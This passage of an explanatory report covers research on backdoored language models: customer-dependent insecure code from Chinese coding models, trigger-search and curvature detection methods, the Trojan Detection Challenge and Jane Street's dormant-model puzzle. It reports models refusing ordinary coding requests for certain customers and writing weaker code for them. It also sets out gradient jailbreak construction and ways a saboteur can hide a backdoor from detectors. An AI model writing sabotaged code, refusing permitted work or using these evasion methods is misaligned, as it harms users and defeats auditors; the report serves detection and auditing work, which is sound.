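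The model wrote 190 applications for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. The American contractor's were 19 percent more likely to be hackable. This comparison is better than Booz Allen's because both customers are defence contractors and the wording is nearly identical. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Even when the model was asked to follow good security practice, applications for the American contractor were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers, though these groups had only 70 applications per prompt.

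These percentages are relative too, so their statistical strength depends on the starting rate. If 50 percent of the Chinese contractor's applications were hackable, a 19 percent relative increase would put the American contractor's rate at about 60 percent. With 190 applications in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 16. If the starting rate were 70 percent, the same relative increase would arise by chance only about one time in 450.

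Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the test. All three gaps disappeared. Luria concludes that the weakness is in the weights and that removing the political training removes it. The first conclusion is well founded if the gap is real, because no outside service was involved. The second needs another control, because unrelated retraining can also remove some backdoors, and nearly removed the voice-triggered one in Whisper. Hirundo would need to retrain a second copy by a similar amount on something non-political and check that the gap survived.

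### Would a real prompt name the customer?

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, objected to how Booz Allen wrote its prompts. He told Fox News that the company might have used unnecessary political or institutional keywords, such as a statement that the user works for the FBI, which a real agent would be unlikely to write. He agreed that different prompts can change a model's output, but thought the published evidence was not enough to establish the cause or to support claims about Chinese models in general.

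Booz Allen answered in its webinar that people do write prompts this way. A startup's programmer might tell the model that a login system must be production-ready because it is for a government contract. That seems plausible, but neither side offered a count of real prompts, which would settle much of the disagreement.

Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, told Fox News that the user may not need to mention the government at all, because coding agents automatically read the files they work on. Many source files begin with a licence header, a few lines that state who owns the code and how others may use it. If the header names a federal agency, the model receives that information even when the programmer types only "fix this bug". The information can also reach the model in other ways, because code assistants draw on open files, imported modules, pasted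 snippets and comments, as *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) describes.

This makes the cue a realistic natural trigger, like those Schuster and colleagues found in copyright notices. But Heim explains only how the cue could reach a model, not whether a header would have the effect Booz Allen measured. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all named the customer in the model's instructions, where the name is prominent and sounds relevant to the task. A name at the top of one file among hundreds may have less influence, or none.

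Heim found the study credible and its results unsurprising, but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had deliberately planted backdoors with these triggers. He also expected the difference in security to be fairly small in practice.

### Sabotage or a side effect of training?

CrowdStrike and Heim both suspect that political training caused the differences. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. A developer might train a model on thousands of examples in which it refuses, deflects or criticises when someone mentions Falun Gong. This training is meant to change what the model says about Falun Gong, but it also adjusts parameters the model uses to write code. The model may then associate the name with unhelpful behaviour in general. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training a model on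 a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. CrowdStrike offers emergent misalignment as a possible explanation and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

A second mechanism is distraction. In the webinar, Booz Allen's staff described models that received an ordinary coding task for a federal agency and wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy before starting on the code. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with military systems, wrote the code anyway, and tried to import six packages that did not exist. But distraction cannot easily explain the largest effect, since Booz Allen had at best partial access to Qwen3-Coder's reasoning.

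Several details fit a side effect better than sabotage, although both mechanisms look like a backdoor from the outside because a cue leads to worse code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. A saboteur who wanted flawed code on Falun Gong's servers would want the model to accept every request. In another example, the code for a Tibetan bank was not valid PHP, the language requested, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it.

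The choice of cues does less to distinguish sabotage from a side effect of political training. The cues match the subjects China censors, as expected if the behaviour is a side effect, but Chinese intelligence also has reasons to break into Uyghur and Tibetan organisations. A US federal agency would be an obvious target for sabotage, but political training might also teach a model to treat such a customer with suspicion.

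The types of flaw would be a better guide to intent. A general loss of quality should produce many kinds of mistake, including ones unrelated to security, whereas a saboteur would prefer a few kinds that an attacker can find and use later. If naming a federal agency made one unusual weakness in login code ten times more common and left everything else unchanged, deliberate planting would become much more plausible. According to Fox News, Booz Allen looked for common flaws, such as passwords written into the code and outdated encryption. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent, and in the webinar its staff compared the flaws to weak mortar in a castle wall rather than a secret gate.

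Whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental matters less to a customer than to a government deciding whether to accuse a developer, because attackers can exploit an accidental flaw just as easily. But an accidental flaw is easier to test for, since nobody has designed it to avoid the auditor's prompts.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

It is unclear how far Booz Allen's results apply to downloaded models. Its report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies among the conditions tested, but a representative told Fox News that the team had accessed the Chinese models online. Heim said that models accessed online may be more prone to bias.

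A company that hosts a model can add hidden instructions, filter the answers, or replace the model between runs. It also knows which account each request comes from. A saboteur with this control could insert a trigger into a chosen customer's input instead of waiting for one to occur naturally, or send that customer's requests to a different model. The company can do none of this once the customer runs the weights on its own machines. A bad result from a hosted service may therefore have nothing to do with the weights, and a good result may come from filters that the downloaded model lacks.

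The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the weights for this reason. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded a leading Chinese model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It warned that results from the developer's service could differ, especially in tests of security and safeguards. It also reproduced some of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in the setup.

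The assessment measured the model's general ability, its skill at hacking, how readily it helped with dangerous requests, and whether text hidden in emails and documents could hijack it. It did not test whether the model wrote worse code for some customers than for others. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, summarises five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. The reports mainly found security weaknesses and agreement with the Chinese government's views. The essay's evidence of worse code on sensitive topics comes from CrowdStrike, not CAISI. It argues that the government should develop testing standards that cover backdoors, and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust programme, including regular tests of Chinese models.

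### Designing a better paired test

Each of the three studies got some parts of the design right.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Downloaded weights | Online, according to its representative | Downloaded weights |
| Main comparison | Sensitive customer and no customer | US agency and no customer | US and Chinese contractors |
| Scoring | AI judge | Scanners, AI review and pattern searches | Working attacks |
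| Where the cue appeared | Model's instructions | Model's instructions | Model's instructions |

A test of whether a model writes worse code for the US government should include at least a Chinese agency, an agency from a third country, and several neutral customers. Irrelevant wording can change the result. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single phrase from a prompt can significantly affect the chance of insecure code, and *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found more flaws as prompts became less clear and complete. The differences between neutral customers show how much variation to expect from wording. If a restaurant, a photographer and a football club produce flaw rates between 17 and 24 percent, a rate of 23 percent for a federal agency is within the expected range.

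The auditor could test Heim's suggestion by taking a real repository and changing only the owner named in its licence headers. One copy would name a federal agency, another a Chinese ministry, and others invented companies. The programmer's request would be the same for every copy and would not mention the customer. If the effect appeared only when the instructions named the agency, Olejnik's objection would be stronger.

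The auditor should run the same weights file that the customer will use. The auditor should also remove the customer's name from the code before anyone scores it, because an AI judge might rate a program more harshly if a comment mentions Tibet. If a model refuses its riskiest tasks for one customer but not for another, the remaining programs are not comparable, so the auditor should count refusals separately and compare only tasks that the model completes for both.

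Finally, the auditor has to correct for the number of cues tested. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by that number. With 120 cues, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0004, and CrowdStrike's published example, with a p-value of about 0.03, would not meet it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, the auditor needs about 410 programs per cue without the correction and about 1,000 with it. Testing all 120 cues and a control would then take roughly 120,000 programs.

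Testing in two stages takes less than a third as many programs as testing in one. The auditor first generates 250 programs for each cue, as CrowdStrike did, and keeps the ten cues with the highest flaw rates. If only one cue has a real effect, and that effect is as large as in the Tibet example, the cue has about a 95 percent chance of being among the ten. The auditor then tests those ten on new tasks, ignoring the first results and correcting for ten comparisons instead of 120. This second stage takes about 700 programs for each cue and for the control, which brings the total to about 38,000.

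## Does knowing the objective help an auditor find the trigger?

The paired tests of Chinese models began with suspected cues and looked for a payload. An auditor who fears a particular payload but has no cue in mind can instead search for inputs that produce the payload, hoping that the trigger is among them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor has to start from the payload, because nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attack objective, meaning the behaviour the saboteur wants. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model that failed routine checks would never go into use.

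One reason they give is that every language model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and inside the network this may look much like a backdoor. A search for anything that changes the model's behaviour would so produce many false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

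Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing the objective helps. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two nearly indistinguishable models, only one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify that model. With language models, the auditing team needed hints about the behaviour.

But the claim is too strong if it covers every defence. Paraphrasing incoming email can destroy a trigger whatever the payload is. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the Microsoft scanner to work without prior knowledge of the trigger or payload, although its last step used a different measure for each planted payload. A backdoor also has to be in the weights, so someone who has the original model can see what changed. Hughes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the auditor has the suspect model's weights but neither its training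 data nor a clean copy.

### Scanning the vocabulary

The full paper, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), tests such an auditor on about 800 backdoored models, built from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads were to comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage Elon Musk. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden, a Gen-Z writing style and, for the last payload, Musk as the topic.

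The simplest search tries candidate words one at a time. The post describes a scan of 12,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus a prepared list of possible triggers. The scans in the paper covered about 24,000 tokens plus the planted trigger. The researchers added each candidate to about 150 prompts, or about 3.6 million runs per scan, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 scans and in the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger made the model comply with 97 percent of harmful requests.

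A real search would be harder, because the planted trigger would not always be on the list. An auditor could find any single-token trigger by scanning the Llama model's whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Testing each token on 150 prompts would take about 19 million runs, which a well-equipped auditor could manage. But there are 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, and testing them all on 150 prompts would take about 2.5 trillion runs.

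Even a trigger that ranks first may not stand out. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful messages, 97 percent of random candidates also flipped the label. In another, trained to comply with harmful requests, 344 candidates worked better than the planted trigger. These other candidates are jailbreaks, inputs that no one planted but that still get a model past its safety training. Hughes and colleagues reasonably suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, and a careful saboteur would avoid such obvious damage. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that developers would probably never release models altered this crudely.

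An approximate guess can be enough to expose a backdoor that responds to meaning. The researchers trained one set of models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe", and in a Llama model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama then set off the payload up to 97 percent of the time. An auditor trying the names of American politicians would soon have found the backdoor, but might have misidentified which president was the intended trigger. Depending on the model, the Musk backdoor produced negative answers in 55 to 100 percent of cases where the answer discussed him, so an auditor working through a list of AI executives like Banerjee's would probably have noticed it. A scan that adds random words to unrelated prompts would miss it.

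### Why a search for the payload finds jailbreaks

An auditor with the weights can also construct a trigger instead of drawing candidates from a list. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds five arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request. It calculates which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tries the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats this up to 300 times. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version that favored endings that weakened the model's internal signs of refusal. Both methods found endings that made models comply, but neither ever recovered the planted trigger.

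The search measures only how close an ending comes to producing the payload, so it cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible five-token endings. If only one in a trillion were a jailbreak, there would be about 34 trillion jailbreaks and perhaps one planted trigger, and the search stops at whichever it reaches first. It is also more likely to find a jailbreak because it improves the ending one token at a time, and half of a jailbreak may weaken the refusal a little, while half of a precise trigger has no effect.

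Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how the two work. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect the refusal from the weights that normally produce it, and a jailbreak merely to make the refusal weaker. Let B measure how strongly the model refuses an input x, and let θ stand for its weights. They calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters each weight's influence on the refusal. The size of the largest such effect, written σ₁, should fall sharply when the input contains a trigger. Each candidate c therefore gets a score of

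ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c),

and a score far below 1 is suspicious. Because M is a second derivative, this is called a curvature method. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, it recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, against 0 percent for both gradient searches.

The comparison favours the curvature method because it ranked candidates from a vocabulary list, while the gradient searches had to build theirs from scratch. The method is more convincing as a filter. Hughes and colleagues took candidates that produced the payload at least 30 percent of the time and kept those with a ρ of 0.80 or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But the filter can't find a trigger that is missing from the list, and it would not have corrected the mistake about the president, since the phrases about Trump and Obama scored between 0.14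 and 0.22, below the cutoff.

Auditors may need other tools to find triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known payload to a condition such as "the year is 2028", using the model's internal activity. They describe their results as preliminary and have stopped pursuing the idea.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that showed the gap between getting a model to produce a payload and finding its trigger. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received the weights, all the target texts, and the triggers for 20 of them as practice material, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Few auditors would know the exact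 words of a payload, let alone have 200 working triggers to learn from.

One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received an entrant's proposed trigger. The other, called recall, compared the proposed triggers with the planted ones. For each target text,

recall = the average, over planted triggers y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) among the proposed triggers x,

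where BLEU is a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

Many entrants scored close to 1.0 for forcing the output, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The best recall was about 0.17, but randomly sampled text scored 0.14 because it shared a few common word sequences with the real triggers. Even the entrants with the best recall may therefore have recovered almost none of the triggers. A standard gradient method scored 0.105, below random text. The ranking averaged the two scores, so an entrant who forced every output but submitted triggers no better than random text would have received 0.57.

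### Jane Street's dormant models

Entrants in a 2026 puzzle faced the opposite problem, because they had the original models for comparison but did not know the payloads. In February, the trading firm Jane Street released a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and a different backdoor. Entrants could download the weights, or query the large models and see their internal activity online. They knew that every model had a backdoor that a specific way of prompting would activate, and they could work out which public models Jane Street had altered.

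*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the answers Jane Street published in May. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved model 1, and nobody solved models 2 or 3.

The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio spelled out in words. Successful entrants could find the payload first by exaggerating the changes that Jane Street had made. If W₀ is the original model's weights and W₁ the altered model's, they built models with weights

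W(α) = W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀).

Setting α to 1 gives the altered model, and higher values amplify its differences from the original. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at an α of about 5, the model began to consistently recite "one point six one eight" without any trigger. Its author then tried other mathematical constants and soon arrived at pi.

A gradient search also helped in this case. Another team's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a search for inputs that produced the golden ratio. Several of the results contained "pi", probably because the backdoor responded to the idea of pi and not just to the exact digits. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended. An entrant reported that the digits produced the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 samples, while some casual mentions of pi or pie worked, in a reply to *Frequently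 Asked Questions / General Support*, a Hugging Face thread that ricsonc opened for Jane Street. A saboteur's own record of the trigger may therefore be a poor guide to what activates the finished model.

Model 1's trigger was a grid of dots and capital O's representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. Given such a grid, the model worked out the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found the trigger by subtracting the original weights from the altered ones, identifying the main directions of change, and listing the vocabulary tokens that lined up with them. Fragments such as ".O" stood out in three early layers. Google's Gemini suggested what the fragments might mean, and typing in a bare grid confirmed the suggestion. Given a grid, model 2 only described its shape. Putting "Solve this:"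 before the grid stopped model 1 from playing the game.

Other entrants looked at the same weights and missed it. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* listed the closest tokens for each layer, but focused on a clean-energy theme in some of the later layers. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, found the dots and O's but discarded them as noise in favour of "October". That word, along with one puzzle creator's mention of an interest in *Sleeper Agents* on a personal website, led Kruger to test dates as triggers. Kruger judged that a trigger had worked if the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times. Kruger announced solutions to all three large models in March and withdrew them all in May, explaining that the models had just been following the prompts.

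A search can also appear to confirm a wrong guess. The team that saw the clean-energy theme guessed that model 1's payload was endless repetition of "ODE", and a gradient search found a nonsense string that produced it. In control tests, searches for one model's supposed payload worked poorly on another model, and searches on the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable triggers. These results suggested that the behaviour was specific to the altered model, but Jane Street had planted a different one.

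*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead from a simple coding task. When asked for a function to check a login, model 1 normally wrote one that compared scrambled passwords, which is safer, but it switched to plain text when its instructions included "Current year: 2025." With 2026 it went back to the safer method. This closely resembles the coding backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 line, and "bananas" did not. An auditor who had tested only the two years might have reported a date trigger.

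Reading triggers from weights remains promising when the auditor has the original model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) applies the idea to a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer if the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:". But in the large Jane Street models, the result can depend heavily on which tokens an auditor takes to be meaningful.

### What a buyer needs to find out

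A buyer deciding whether to adopt a model doesn't need to find the trigger. If the model sends passwords to a stranger during a realistic task, the buyer can reject it without knowing what triggered the behavior.

A payload that appears only after an artificial search is weaker evidence of a backdoor, and its value depends on how often the same search produces the payload in clean models. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a backdoor, and the search is certain to produce the payload if it does. If the search would also produce the payload in 90 percent of clean models, as a search for jailbreaks might, finding it raises the probability of a backdoor only to 5.5 percent. If the search would produce it in only 5 percent of clean models, the probability rises to 51 percent. The buyer therefore has to run the same search on comparable models to estimate this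 rate.

The trigger itself matters to a company that has already used the model and wants to search its logs for past firings. A nonsense string found by gradient search would almost certainly not appear in those logs.

A failed search doesn't prove that the model is clean, which is what a buyer would most like. By Kruger's count, about 100 people entered the Jane Street contest, and nobody solved two of its three large models even though everyone knew that the backdoors were there. If a search finds 42 percent of backdoors and never flags a clean model, finding nothing lowers a 5 percent probability of a backdoor to about 3 percent. A failed black-box search would barely lower the probability of a backdoor whose trigger works like a digital signature.

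Detectors that judge a whole model without looking for its trigger have a similar limit. In one round of TrojAI, a US government research programme, the four best teams perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. Their results varied much more on 12 models with less reliable triggers, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). A saboteur may therefore avoid detection by accepting a less reliable trigger.

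Saboteurs can also train a model to hide the internal signs of a backdoor, but this can make the backdoor work less often. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their internal activity on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Backdoors that made the tone negative worked 68 percent of the time on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests worked about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without this constraint.

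A buyer also can't count on removing a backdoor without finding it. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the models' attention heads, the compliance backdoor's success rate fell from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When they deleted 90 percent of the parts they targeted, the negative-tone backdoor fired more often, and the models' general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

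A buyer can get a useful answer to a narrower question, such as whether this copy of the model will leak credentials in more than one in 10,000 of the company's tasks. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent tests without a leak would rule out a leak rate above that with 95 percent confidence, if the tests resemble the company's real use and someone checks every tool call.
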